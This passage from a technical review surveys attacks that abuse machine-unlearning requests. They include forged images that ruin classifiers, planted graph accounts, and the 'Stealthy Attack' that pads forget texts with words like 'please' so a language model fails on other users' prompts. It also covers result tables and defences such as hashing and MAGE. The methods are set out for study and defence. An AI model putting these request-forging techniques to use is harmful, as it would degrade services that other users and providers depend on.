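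The vector $v$ is the direction in which the retain loss rises fastest at the new weights. The attacker holds $v$ fixed while differentiating the bracket, changes the pixels so that the forget gradient points further along $v$, then recomputes $v$ and repeats. The full derivative of the forget gradient with respect to the pixels would be a huge table, with one entry for each pair of a pixel value and a weight, but standard software computes its product with $v$ without building the table.

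The search tends to reinforce itself. At first, $v$ is short because a trained model is close to a minimum of the retain loss. Once the simulated step starts to move in a direction where that loss curves steeply, $v$ grows and points the search further that way.

Huang and colleagues ran the experiments on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet, with requests of 10 to 100 images. As in their test of genuine images, they used a single unlearning step for each request. They chose step sizes that worked properly on honest requests. After those requests, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 98% to 99% on the retain set and 87% to 88% on test images. For each request size, they tried five random starting sets and searched for the best attack settings.

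The table shows how many points the forged images lowered retain accuracy, compared with honest requests of the same size. The first number is the largest drop among the five sets, and the number in brackets is the mean. For the last column, the attacker prepared the images on a substitute model.

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | ImageNet, white-box | CIFAR-10, prepared on a substitute |
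|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.7 (90.7) | 70.6 (32.0) | 68.0 (48.4) |
| 20 | 95.1 (93.2) | 96.4 (79.6) | 37.4 (29.4) |
| 50 | 94.4 (91.9) | 96.8 (94.8) | 14.2 (11.6) |
| 100 | 95.5 (92.4) | 96.9 (96.7) | 3.9 (3.6) |

An attacker with full access to the weights needed only ten images out of 50,000 to ruin the CIFAR-10 model. Altering pixels did far more damage than choosing among genuine images, which never produced an error above 30.9% in the trials. The attacked model's test accuracy fell as low as 3.6%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, so the model had become systematically wrong.

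Ten images were less reliable on ImageNet, where the mean drop was 32 points with a standard deviation of 27, so the outcome depended heavily on the starting images. Every set of 50 or more did severe damage. The search also takes little compute. A thousand steps took about 72 seconds on one GPU for CIFAR-10, and between 13 and 30 minutes for ImageNet.

An attacker can target one class by measuring the loss on that class alone. Huang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and report large accuracy drops in the chosen class, while accuracy on the other classes fell by less than ten points. Even so, such an attack could be easy to detect. If the chosen class lost 80 points and the other nine lost close to ten each, overall accuracy would fall by about 17 points, which any routine test would reveal. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to keep accuracy on the other classes much closer to normal.

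### Why the retain loss and the KL penalty failed

Huang and colleagues repeated the white-box attack on gradient difference and the KL penalty, the two variants of gradient ascent meant to protect the retain set. Neither helped, and the largest drop at each request size ranged from 89.3 to 94.0 points on CIFAR-10 and from 93.7 to 96.8 points on ImageNet.

This is probably because unlearning took only one step. The KL penalty measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original model's. Before the first step, the two models are identical, so the penalty is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is also zero. It can pull the weights back only from the second step onward. The retain loss has almost the same problem, because training has already brought its gradient close to zero. NPO would not have helped either, because its first step is the same as gradient ascent's.

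These results are therefore good evidence about small requests that a provider handles in one large step, but much weaker evidence about the protective terms in general. Over many small steps, both terms would start to counteract the damage as soon as performance on the retain set dropped. An attacker could simulate all those steps and search for images that still do damage, but Huang and colleagues did not test how well that works.

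The same caution applies to their finding that the attacker doesn't need to know which unlearning method the provider uses. When they prepared requests of 20 images for one of the three methods and submitted them to another, the largest drops stayed between 91 and 95 points in every combination. But if all three methods take nearly the same first step, an attack on one is bound to work on the others.

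### Attacking without the weights

In the black-box version, the attacker can't differentiate through the unlearning step. They can only submit a trial request and learn the retain loss afterwards. To estimate the gradient, they pick a random direction $\Delta$ of length 1 in the space of pixels, try a small change in that direction and the opposite one, and compare the losses:

$$\nabla g(X)\;\approx\;\frac{g(X+\Delta)-g(X-\Delta)}{2}\,\Delta ,$$

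where $g(X)$ is the retain loss after the model has unlearned $X$. If the first change does more damage than the second, the attacker moves the images along $\Delta$, and otherwise the other way. The full algorithm keeps several candidate alterations at once and discards the weaker ones after each round.

Ten CIFAR-10 images have 30,720 pixel values in total, so a random direction captures on average only 1/30,720 of the squared length of the true gradient. With 100 images, the fraction is ten times smaller. This is probably why the attack generally did less damage with larger requests, as the next table shows. The last two columns are for attackers who have no training images and start from random pixels or from CIFAR-100 images. Where there are two numbers, they are again the largest and mean drops in retain accuracy.

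| Images in the request | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, from random pixels | CIFAR-10, from CIFAR-100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.1 (39.0) | 80.3 (69.0) | 67.1 | 30.7 |
| 20 | 35.0 (27.0) | 92.8 (59.5) | 65.3 | 26.6 |
| 50 | 20.3 (15.6) | 94.6 (55.8) | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 15.3 (11.9) | 56.0 (26.4) | 20.9 | 8.6 |

The first column conflicts with other parts of the same paper. The text of the 2024 preprint reports a drop of up to 89.6 points on the retain set for this attack on CIFAR-10, but the largest drop in the detailed results is 42.06 points. The preprint's abstract gives a test accuracy of 8.5% after the attack, and Huang and colleagues kept that figure in the abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2025. Honest requests left test accuracy at 87% to 88%, so 8.5% is a drop of nearly 80 points. That is consistent with the 89.6-point figure but not with the detailed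 results, in which test accuracy never falls by more than 38 points.

The published abstract therefore supports the higher figure, but there is no breakdown by request size. The attack reached 67 points when it started from random pixels, so it can do better than 42. The largest drop that the detailed CIFAR-10 results support is about 67 points, and 89.6 is plausible but unconfirmed.

The larger practical problem is still the number of trials, which a live service is unlikely to allow. Even with one candidate and one random direction per step, 1,000 steps require at least 2,000 trial unlearnings. Each must start from the same original model and be followed by a report of the retain loss. When Huang and colleagues timed the attack on ImageNet, they averaged five random directions per estimate, which raises the minimum to 10,000.

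An attacker can avoid the trials by preparing the images on a substitute model. The substitute in these experiments was another ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, so the attacker knew the right architecture and had the right data. The drop was still as large as 68 points with ten images, but only about 4 with 100.

A likely explanation is that the search aligns the forged images' gradients on the substitute model, but they align less well on a different model. There they partly cancel, as the gradients of randomly chosen images do, and they cancel more in larger requests. If the damage were inversely proportional to the number of images, a mean drop of 48.4 points with ten images would become 24.2 points with 20, 9.7 with 50 and 4.8 with 100. The measured drops were 29.4, 11.6 and 3.6. An attacker who has to work on a substitute therefore does best with a small request, which also attracts the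 least attention.

### A case simple enough to prove

Huang and colleagues also prove that a forged request can ruin a simple linear classifier. Its weights are the same kind of sum as in the two-weight example of camouflaged poisoning:

$$\hat h=\sum_i y_i x_i .$$

The provider unlearns an item by subtracting $y_i x_i$ from the weights. If the request is genuine, this gives exactly the weights that training without the item would have given, so the method is perfect by the usual definition.

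The attacker shifts each of $m$ forget items a distance $\varepsilon$ along the classifier's own weights:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,y\,\frac{\hat h}{\lVert \hat h\rVert}.$$

When the provider subtracts $y\,x'$, it removes the item's real contribution and also a small piece of $\hat h$ itself. The label appears twice and cancels, so every forged item removes a piece in the same direction. After all $m$ subtractions the weights are

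$$\tilde h=\hat h-\sum_{\text{forget}} y\,x-\frac{\varepsilon m}{\lVert\hat h\rVert}\,\hat h .$$

The theorem assumes random items with very many dimensions, so each item is about 1 unit long and any two are nearly perpendicular. With 100 training items, for example, the weights $\hat h$ are about $\sqrt{100}=10$ units long. A retained item's *margin*, $y_i x_i^{\top}\hat h$, is positive when the classifier labels the item correctly. Before unlearning, the margin is about 1, and nearly all of it comes from the item's own contribution to the weights.

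An honest request for 25 items leaves this margin at about 1, because the items it subtracts are nearly perpendicular to the retained one. If the attacker shifts each of the 25 by $\varepsilon=0.5$, the margin becomes

$$1-\frac{0.5\times 25}{10}=-0.25 .$$

The same calculation applies to every retained item, so the classifier now gets all of them wrong. The forged request has in effect subtracted 1.25 times the original weights, which reverses the classifier's predictions. The attacker needed to know $\hat h$ and their own items, but nothing about the retain set.

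The proof shows that an unlearning method can match retraining exactly on every genuine request and still fail completely on a forged one. The method in the theorem fails because it subtracts whatever the sender uploads.

The theorem has serious limits as an explanation of what happens in neural networks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of them. The attacker in the example controls a quarter of the training data, and a shift of 0.5 is half the length of an item. In general, the attack needs more than $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$ forged items, which is more than the whole training set when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and there are 100 training items. The real attack, by contrast, used ten images out of 50,000.

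The theorem's method sums the contributions of the items in a request, so a larger request does more damage. The experiments averaged the gradients instead, and ten images could do almost as much damage as 100. The theorem also requires far more dimensions than training items. Taken literally, its condition requires about 170,000 dimensions for a 99% guarantee with 100 items, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. A classifier trained on so little data for its size can't predict new items well, so the proof covers a model that has memorised its training set without learning much from it.

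Huang and colleagues suspect that neural networks fail for another reason, which is that a small change to an image's pixels can greatly change its gradient. This agrees with the results for pushing, where a barely visible change made an image much more influential.

### Other methods and later attacks

Huang and colleagues attacked only gradient ascent and its two variants. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tested pushing on a wider range of methods, using CIFAR-100 and requests covering 5% of the training data. After pushing, the model put inputs into the attacker's chosen class 79% of the time with first-order unlearning, 82% with second-order, 68% with unrolling SGD, 74% with amnesiac unlearning and 79% with SISA. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 0.7 to 4.2 points.

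The SISA result can't come from a request forged after training, because SISA retrains without the named items, and leaving out an image that was never in the training set changes nothing. Zhou and colleagues set aside part of the training data for each attack, so the altered images were presumably in the training set from the start. Their comparison suggests that images near the decision boundary are influential under many unlearning methods, but it doesn't test the forged uploads that Hu and colleagues considered.

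Their own attack also relies on planted data. The attacker contributes several groups of images, chosen so that deleting each group pushes the weights in a different known direction. After training, the attacker picks a target and requests deletion of whichever groups push the model towards it. On CIFAR-100 this succeeded 88% to 92% of the time across the same five methods, and ordinary accuracy fell by four to six points. Its advantage over camouflaged poisoning is that the attacker can choose the target after training and change it between requests. However, the attacker needs the model's weights to make that choice, and a handful of groups can push the weights in only a few of the millions of possible directions.

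Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Attack by Unlearning*, used planted data to attack graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them, such as accounts in a social network. The attacker opens new accounts, chooses their profiles and links, waits for the provider to train the model, and then asks for the accounts to be deleted. The attacker designs these accounts so that the model loses accuracy when the provider approximately unlearns them. Until then the model works normally, even when other people delete their accounts.

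Zhang and colleagues' attacker never sees the target model or its outputs. The attacker collects the public graph, trains a substitute model, and uses it to predict the missing labels. They then simulate unlearning on the substitute with gradient updates and optimise the new accounts, much as Huang and colleagues optimise pixels. The paper reports significant losses of accuracy across several datasets and unlearning methods. Unlike camouflaged poisoning, this attack depends on the error in approximate unlearning. Once the provider deletes the new accounts, the original graph remains, so full retraining would produce a normal model.

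Some attacks aim for damage that ordinary accuracy tests would miss. In *FedMUA* (2025), a malicious participant in federated learning finds the training items that most affect the prediction for one target, then submits an unlearning request that shifts those items' features towards the target's. Changing the items' labels instead would be easier for the server to detect. Stronger settings made the attack more effective but reduced the model's general performance. The attack in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) leaves the predicted labels unchanged but corrupts the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. A test that only counts correct labels can't detect this, but the corrupted estimates would mislead a doctor who uses the model's confidence to decide which scans to check again.

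All these experiments also leave out other people's requests. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, point out that a large service would receive malicious requests mixed with ordinary ones, which could make an attack worse or weaken it. For a single step of gradient ascent, there is reason to expect that mixing would weaken it. Suppose a provider waits until it has 100 images to forget and ten of them are forged. The step follows the average gradient, so the forged images have a tenth of the influence they would have alone. If the honest images' gradients are short, the weights move about a tenth as far in the harmful direction, and under the quadratic approximation the damage from curvature is about a hundredth as large. An attacker who expects this can look for images with longer gradients, so waiting makes the attack harder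 but doesn't limit how much damage it can do.

Attackers can also optimise forged text. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) attacks language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attacker wants the model to give wrong answers after unlearning, with reasoning that still looks convincing. Words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so the attacker uses gradients to search for harmful token substitutions. The paper reports that this generally worked better than choosing the most harmful items from the real training data.

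## How can common words in a request spoil a language model's answers to other people?

An attacker can damage a language model by submitting unlearning requests for ordinary sentences that use common words such as "please" more often than usual. The attacker does not need to search for unusual tokens. The attack exploits a side effect of unlearning that also occurs with honest requests. The model often learns to recognise the forgotten text and to respond as if it lacked the relevant knowledge whenever that text appears in a prompt.

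### Forgotten text as a signal

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, tested whether unlearning removes the target data or only hides it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on part of TOFU, held back another part, and then used gradient difference or NPO to unlearn some of the fine-tuning data. A model that had lost this data should process it like the held-back questions.

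Before unlearning, the models' internal activations looked similar for all the questions. Afterwards, the activations for the forgotten questions formed a separate group, far from those for both the retained and the never-seen questions, so the models could still recognise the forgotten questions.

The researchers then put a forgotten question and an ordinary one in the same prompt. For example, a prompt might ask where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon*, an invented book that the model has unlearned. Models that answered the ordinary questions well when asked them alone answered them less well in the joint prompts, where the activations moved towards the region of the forgotten questions.

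Correct unlearning would not spoil answers to other questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used a single prompt to ask about one forgotten author and one retained author from the TOFU benchmark. A model retrained without the forget set made up an answer about the first and answered correctly about the second. A model trained to prefer refusals gave a single refusal to both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget prompts without changing the model's weights, also did much worse on retained questions when they shared a prompt with forget questions, because it often classified the whole prompt as forgotten.

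Gradient ascent scored about the same on retained questions with or without a forgotten question beside them, although its scores were lower to begin with. One possible reason is that plain gradient ascent uses no retain examples. Gradient difference trains the model to answer one set of prompts badly and another well, which rewards it for distinguishing between them.

However, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) found a large drop for plain gradient ascent too, using *BLUR*, a benchmark of such joint prompts. After a model unlearned Harry Potter, its ROUGE-L recall on questions about other fiction fell from 0.311 to 0.142 when a Harry Potter question came first. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with unlearning, because any model may answer a question differently when another comes with it, and they give no score for the original model on joint prompts.

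A single term that is common in the unlearning data can spoil a model's answers. Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the texts used to unlearn hazardous biology, leaving the right answer in place. The original model generally did slightly better after the swap, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by 28 percentage points, close to random guessing.

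Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) made the same swap with more methods in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two related methods, and by 43.3% for NPO and other preference-based methods. They compare the forgotten term to a backdoor trigger, except that here the provider creates the trigger through its own unlearning.

Hu, Kale and colleagues got a different result for NPO than Dang and colleagues did. They swapped in terms drawn at random from a list of common ones. This lowered RMU's score by 11 points but hardly affected gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. Dang and colleagues always used the same very common term, so the difference may come from how often any one term appears in the forget texts. The training settings could also explain it.

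### Why the loss cannot separate the words

So far, the signal has been a forgotten question or a term closely tied to the forgotten subject. An ordinary word can become a signal too, because of how gradient ascent treats a sentence. For a sentence of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, it minimises

$$L_f(x;\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. Each term makes one token less likely in its context, and every term has the same weight.

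Suppose the request contains the sentence "The author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born in 1988". Ideally, the model would answer as if it had no information about the book when a prompt mentions the title, and answer normally when a prompt mentions only "the author". But in the loss term for "Watermelon", the context is only "The author of", so training changes how the model responds to those ordinary words. In the loss term for "born", the context includes the title, but "author" already makes "born" a likely word. Weakening the link between "author" and "born" therefore lowers the loss just as well as weakening the link between the title and "born".

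The model also mixes the words of the context together. It turns them into a representation $e_{<t}$ and predicts the next token from that, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta L_f=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(x_t\mid e_{<t};\theta)}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{\partial e_{<t}}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \log p(x_t\mid e_{<t};\theta)}{\partial e_{<t}}\right].$$

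The first part changes how the model makes a prediction from the representation, and the second changes how it builds the representation from the context. Neither part marks which words carry the knowledge to be forgotten. A provider could leave out the terms that predict ordinary words, but those words would still be in the context when the model predicts "1988". The provider would also have to decide which words are ordinary, and "born in 1988" could count as ordinary words or as knowledge to be forgotten.

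The other common methods have the same problem. With question-and-answer data, the loss usually covers only the answer, but each term in it is conditioned on every word of the question. NPO's multiplier applies to a whole answer, so it cannot weight some words more than others. "I don't know" training teaches the model to refuse in response to the whole question, including its ordinary words.

Honest requests don't spoil a model's answers to prompts containing "the" or "who", because the retain examples also contain those words and the retain loss trains the model to keep answering such prompts. This protection is weak for a word that is common in the forget set but rare in the retain examples.

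Suppose the provider trains on equal numbers of forget and retain prompts, and "please" appears in a third of the forget prompts but only 1% of the retain prompts. About 97% of the training prompts that contain "please" then come from the forget set. In TOFU's 10% forget set, which has 20 questions about each of 20 authors, "please" would appear in about 133 of the 400 questions. Training would therefore link "please" to acting ignorant more than six times as often as it would any one author's name.

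### The Stealthy Attack

Many of the same researchers turned this weakness into an attack. Ren, Dai and colleagues presented the *Stealthy Attack* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (2025). The attacker has no control over the unlearning algorithm and only rewrites some of the forget texts so that a chosen common word appears more often. The request is forged because its wording no longer matches the training data, but its facts are real and its sentences sound natural.

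Ren and colleagues tested the attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with "please" and "then" as the chosen words. On TOFU, where the added words made up 2.13% of the tokens, they used gradient difference, NPO with a retain loss, and "I don't know" training. On RWKU, where the added words made up 1.12%, they used only the first two methods because the forget texts were not in question-and-answer form.

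The next table shows the results for forgetting 10% of TOFU. The score is ROUGE-L recall, averaged over questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts. Each cell compares an honest request with an attack, and the attack figures are averages over five runs.

| Model and method | Prompts with the chosen words, honest → attack | Other prompts, honest → attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.683 → 0.160 | 0.702 → 0.752 |
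| Llama, NPO | 0.732 → 0.217 | 0.734 → 0.765 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.496 → 0.164 | 0.549 → 0.574 |
| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.405 → 0.056 | 0.426 → 0.378 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.556 → 0.012 | 0.573 → 0.584 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.437 → 0.192 | 0.499 → 0.515 |

In the worst case, Mistral gave almost no correct text when prompts contained the chosen words. The words had little effect before unlearning, when Llama scored 0.926 with them and 0.940 without. Scores on other prompts rose slightly in five of the six attacks. The models still forgot what they were asked to forget. After gradient difference, for example, Llama's recall on the forgotten answers was 0.008, compared with 0.005 after an honest request.

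Forgetting 5% of TOFU instead of 10% weakened the attack in some cases. At 5%, the attack on Llama with NPO lowered the score on prompts with the chosen words from 0.741 to 0.552. Ren and colleagues suggest that the larger request did more damage because it took more training steps. Stopping early would not necessarily help, because the models began to react to the common words and to forget the target at about the same time, between steps 10 and 20.

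The outcome also varied a lot between runs for Llama with gradient difference and 5% of TOFU. Prompts with the chosen words scored 0.236 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.270. Scores cannot fall below zero, so at least one of the five runs must have scored close to 0.5 or higher, compared with 0.662 after an honest request. An attacker with only one try could not rely on this combination. Mistral's collapse with NPO was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.018.

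The RWKU experiments are closer to a real request because each one made the model forget a single real person, and the attack did less damage in them than on TOFU. On prompts with the chosen words, Llama's score fell from 0.607 to 0.415 with gradient difference and from 0.450 to 0.382 with NPO. Mistral's fell from 0.589 to 0.289 with gradient difference and from 0.536 to 0.392 with NPO. Scores on other prompts also fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 in three of the four cases, so the damage was slightly easier to notice than on TOFU.

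### What an ordinary test would miss

A provider could easily approve the attacked model if it checks only that the model has forgotten the target and still answers the usual test questions. In the Llama results for gradient difference, if a share $s$ of the test prompts contains the chosen words, the average score is $0.752-0.592s$ after the attack and $0.702-0.019s$ after an honest request. The attacked model scores higher as long as fewer than about 9% of the prompts contain the words. At 2%, it would score 0.740, compared with 0.702 for the honestly unlearned model.

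Standard evaluations make this failure easy to overlook. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82% tested the model on separate sets of forget and retain questions. Such tests don't show what happens when one prompt contains both kinds of text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists this failure separately from the recovery of forgotten knowledge, which has received much more attention.

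A provider could ask each test question twice, with and without a common word, but it would not know which word to try. Looking for unusual forget texts may not help either, because the attack still worked after Ren and colleagues removed the examples with the highest loss. Low-rank updates, which train only a small number of added weights, did not stop it. The same paper proposes a remedy, Scope-aware Unlearning, which trains the model to answer ordinary questions even when forget text appears beside them.

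How much damage the attack appears to do also depends on the measure. A refusal, a confident falsehood and gibberish can all score close to zero on ROUGE-L, although they would affect users very differently. Ren and colleagues also report the probability of the right answer and the truth ratio, and describe both as highly consistent with ROUGE-L. That holds for gradient difference and NPO, but not for "I don't know" training. On Llama with 10% of TOFU, the attack cut that method's ROUGE-L score on prompts with the chosen words from 0.496 to 0.164, while the probability of the right answer fell only from 0.594 to 0.561.

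The likely reason is that the probability measure feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time. A model that has learned to open with a refusal may still assign a high probability to each later token of the right answer. Its knowledge is mostly intact, but a person who writes "please" gets a refusal. A provider that tracked only probabilities would see almost nothing wrong.

### How far the result reaches

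The independent tests with joint prompts and swapped terms support the mechanism, but they did not repeat the Stealthy Attack. *From Anchors to Supervision* cites the attack in its warning about forget texts from users. The attack's experiments cover two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues calls for tests of unlearning on much larger models. The scores don't show whether a chosen word is enough by itself or the phrasing around it matters.

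Ren and colleagues tested only methods that fine-tune the model. The added words would not work against a provider that retrained from scratch or unlearned its own copy of each text, though the CleanSlate experiments show that the right texts are hard to find. The way RMU reacts to a single forgotten term suggests that it might be vulnerable to the attack, but none of these studies tested RMU on a request padded with common words.

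*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* tests an attack on reasoning models with four unlearning methods, including RMU. The attack appends the same 20 optimised tokens to every forget item and aims to spoil the answers to 20 chosen questions. This attacker has more control over which answers go wrong than someone who adds "please", but needs the target model or a substitute to prepare the request.

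An attacker may not need to alter any text. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who floods a provider with requests in a short time, so that the repeated updates degrade the model for everybody. Song, Kim and colleagues found in *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025) that deletion requests can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* measures how well its attack using genuine requests works. The attacker picks removable entities whose internal representations overlap with the target's. The experiments tested gradient ascent and NPO on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with targets from general knowledge, medicine and a dataset about demographic groups. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for factual correctness, which avoids the weakness of counting matching words.

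On average, the score for the targets fell by 0.331, compared with 0.052 after random requests of the same size. In the worst case, Llama's score for demographic groups fell from 0.850 to 0.281. In that domain, removing one entity per target lowered Llama's score by 0.117, while removing sixteen lowered it by 0.417. When the attacker chose the entities with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of the 7-billion-parameter target model, the score fell by only between 0.090 and 0.168.

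The paper calls the damage selective because scores for unrelated entities fell by only 0.082 on average, but some of the damage was broader. When Llama unlearned, through gradient ascent, the entities chosen to harm general knowledge, its score for unrelated entities fell from 0.760 to 0.588, and its average loss on its own earlier answers about them rose to 30.7 per token. A loss that high means the model now gave those answers almost no probability, so a provider that compared the models before and after unlearning on unrelated questions would have noticed the problem. The random requests were also a limited control, because they matched the attack in size but not necessarily in how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities.

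## Can a provider tell a harmful request from an honest one?

The attacks described so far assume that the provider unlearns whatever it receives. It could inspect each request first, but the checks it can run depend on how much of the training data it has kept.

### When only fingerprints of the data remain

The cloud company in Hu and colleagues' setting has no training data, but the developer could send it a cryptographic hash of every training image to check requests against. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so this check would reject forged images but also genuine copies in another file format. Hu and colleagues warn that refusing a legitimate request could lead to a GDPR fine. The list of hashes is also a privacy risk, because anyone who holds it can check whether an image was in the training data.

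The company could instead use membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data. Hu and colleagues consider this too inaccurate and too computationally demanding. It works especially badly on models that generalise well, because they behave similarly on new images and training images.

*Perceptual* hashes tolerate small changes. An average hash, for example, shrinks the image to a small grey grid and records whether each cell is brighter than the average. Two versions of a photograph give nearly the same string of bits, so the provider can accept any image whose hash is close enough to a stored one. Huang and colleagues tested four such hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet) and LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look by comparing a neural network's internal activations for them.

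They imitated honest users by saving 100 CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at several quality levels. They imitated attackers by forging the same images, once with no limit on the changes and once keeping each image within a fixed distance of the original throughout the search.

They scored each check by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen forged image is further from its stored original than a randomly chosen honest copy is from its own. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose three honest copies are at distances 4, 6 and 8 from their originals, and three forged images are at distances 1, 2 and 5. The forged image is further away in only one of the nine pairs (5 against 4), so the AUROC is about 0.11. Any cut-off that accepts all three honest copies also accepts all three forgeries.

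When the attacker could change images without limit, most of the checks scored above 0.7. When the attacker kept the changes small, the scores often dropped well below 0.5, because saving an image as a JPEG altered it more than the attack did. LPIPS was very effective against the unlimited changes but was the worst check against the small ones. Keeping the changes small made the attack only slightly less harmful.

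Reversing the rule to reject the images closest to the originals would use the information in a score far below 0.5, but it would also reject people who had kept perfect copies. An attacker could avoid the reversed rule by making slightly larger changes. These checks fail because they measure how an image looks, whereas the harm depends on its gradient.

Fingerprints are still useful against cruder attacks. Huang and colleagues expect them to catch requests that start from random pixels or another dataset's images, because nothing in the training data resembles those.

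### Replacing each upload with the stored original

Keeping the full training set does not improve the distance check much. When Huang and colleagues compared submitted images with stored ones pixel by pixel, forgeries with only small changes passed that test too.

Their nearest-match protocol unlearns the closest stored image instead of the upload. It is much stronger because it discards the attacker's alterations. Honest users also benefit, since the model unlearns the image it was trained on rather than a degraded copy.

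The protocol still needs a distance cut-off, because every image has a nearest match, even one made of random pixels. If a user resends a photograph that the provider has already deleted, the nearest match will be somebody else's picture. Without a cut-off, an attacker could repeat the request and remove a whole group of similar images. The provider also has to check that the sender has a right to the matched image. A distance check can't do that, because a copy of another person's photograph matches perfectly.

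An attacker can get past this protocol by choosing harmful combinations of their own real images or by planting camouflage images before training. In both cases, the stored images are exactly the ones the attacker wants the provider to unlearn. Jasiorski and colleagues make a similar point about hash checks, which can reject items from outside the training set but don't limit which items within it an attacker chooses.

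A provider could look up its own copy of a submitted text in the same way, which would remove any words the attacker had added. But text is harder to match than images, because the same fact or passage can appear in many documents.

### Text that looks normal

A provider without a stored copy can only look for something odd in the text itself. Ren and colleagues tested one such filter against their Stealthy Attack, which adds "please" or "then" to about a third of the forget texts. The filter removes the texts with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicts least well. The researchers set it to remove the same proportion of texts as the attack had altered.

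The table shows ROUGE-L recall averaged over three unlearning methods (gradient difference, NPO and "I don't know" training) for requests to forget 10% of TOFU. Recall should be high on prompts with the chosen words and low on the forgotten answers. The last row gives results for a repair applied after unlearning.

| | Llama, prompts with the chosen words | Llama, forgotten answers | Mistral, prompts with the chosen words | Mistral, forgotten answers |
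|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest request | 0.637 | 0.076 | 0.466 | 0.017 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.180 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Attack, high-loss texts removed | 0.336 | 0.124 | 0.181 | 0.072 |
| Attack, further training afterwards | 0.537 | 0.343 | 0.213 | 0.304 |

The filter recovered about a third of the lost score on Llama and a quarter on Mistral. Ren and colleagues call it ineffective, which is fair given how badly damaged the models remained. It also made forgetting slightly worse, presumably because it removed texts that the models were supposed to forget.

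The filter fails because the altered texts are ordinary English. "Could you please tell me" is highly predictable to a language model, so adding it to a question hardly raises the loss. If the provider measures the loss on the answer alone, as is common with question-and-answer data, the change to the question matters even less. Texts with a high loss are more likely to contain unusual names and facts, which are often the reason for an honest request.

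Counting words across the whole request might work better. A request in which a third of the questions contain "please" would stand out from ordinary questions, even if no single question looks strange. Ren and colleagues did not test this. An attacker who expected this check could spread the additions over many common words, but each word might then have less effect.

### Letting the provider write the forget set

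*From Anchors to Supervision* (April 2026) proposes MAGE, a system in which the user submits only a name or a short description, so the provider has no submitted texts to inspect. The provider then builds the forget set by questioning the model, much as CONFS does.

Suppose the request is to forget Taylor Swift. MAGE prompts the model ten times for short statements about her and extracts the people, places, dates and works mentioned in each answer. It keeps items that appear in at least 20% of the answers (30% for the less familiar authors in TOFU). It then prompts the model to explain how each item relates to Swift, which produces more items, and links them all in a graph. Links are stronger between items that the model mentioned together more often.

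MAGE turns the graph into training data by taking random walks that favour strong links. For each pair of linked items, it has the model write a statement and then a question whose answer is the target, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" It also writes questions about neighbouring subjects, such as "Ed Sheeran", that the model should still answer. The procedure took about 88 rounds of questioning per famous person in RWKU and 14 per author in TOFU. With up to ten queries a round, that is at most about 880 queries per person and 140 per author, which is little work compared with retraining.

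If a requester submits a name instead of writing the texts to be forgotten, an attacker can't pad the request with the word "please" or invent facts. Requests are also easier to review, since a person can judge a name more quickly than a thousand training examples.

However, a forget set recovered from the model can be incomplete. For one of TOFU's fictional authors, MAGE found the birthplace, a prize and some book titles, but missed the author's gender and parents' jobs. It also produced two birth years, one of them wrong, and some book titles that do not exist.

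The false statements seem to matter less than one might expect. The researchers had GPT-4 mark each item in the RWKU forget sets as correct or incorrect, then built sets ranging from entirely false to entirely true. Gradient ascent gave similar results on all of them. This looks inconsistent with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which adding facts the model had never learned caused extra damage. The difference may be because MAGE's false statements come from the model, so they may follow associations it has. The answer to every question is also the target's name, even when the question is inaccurate.

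Unlearning can also do a lot of damage to a model's other knowledge. The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, averaged over eight famous people. The comparison set consists of questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia, and TriviaQA is a general trivia test.

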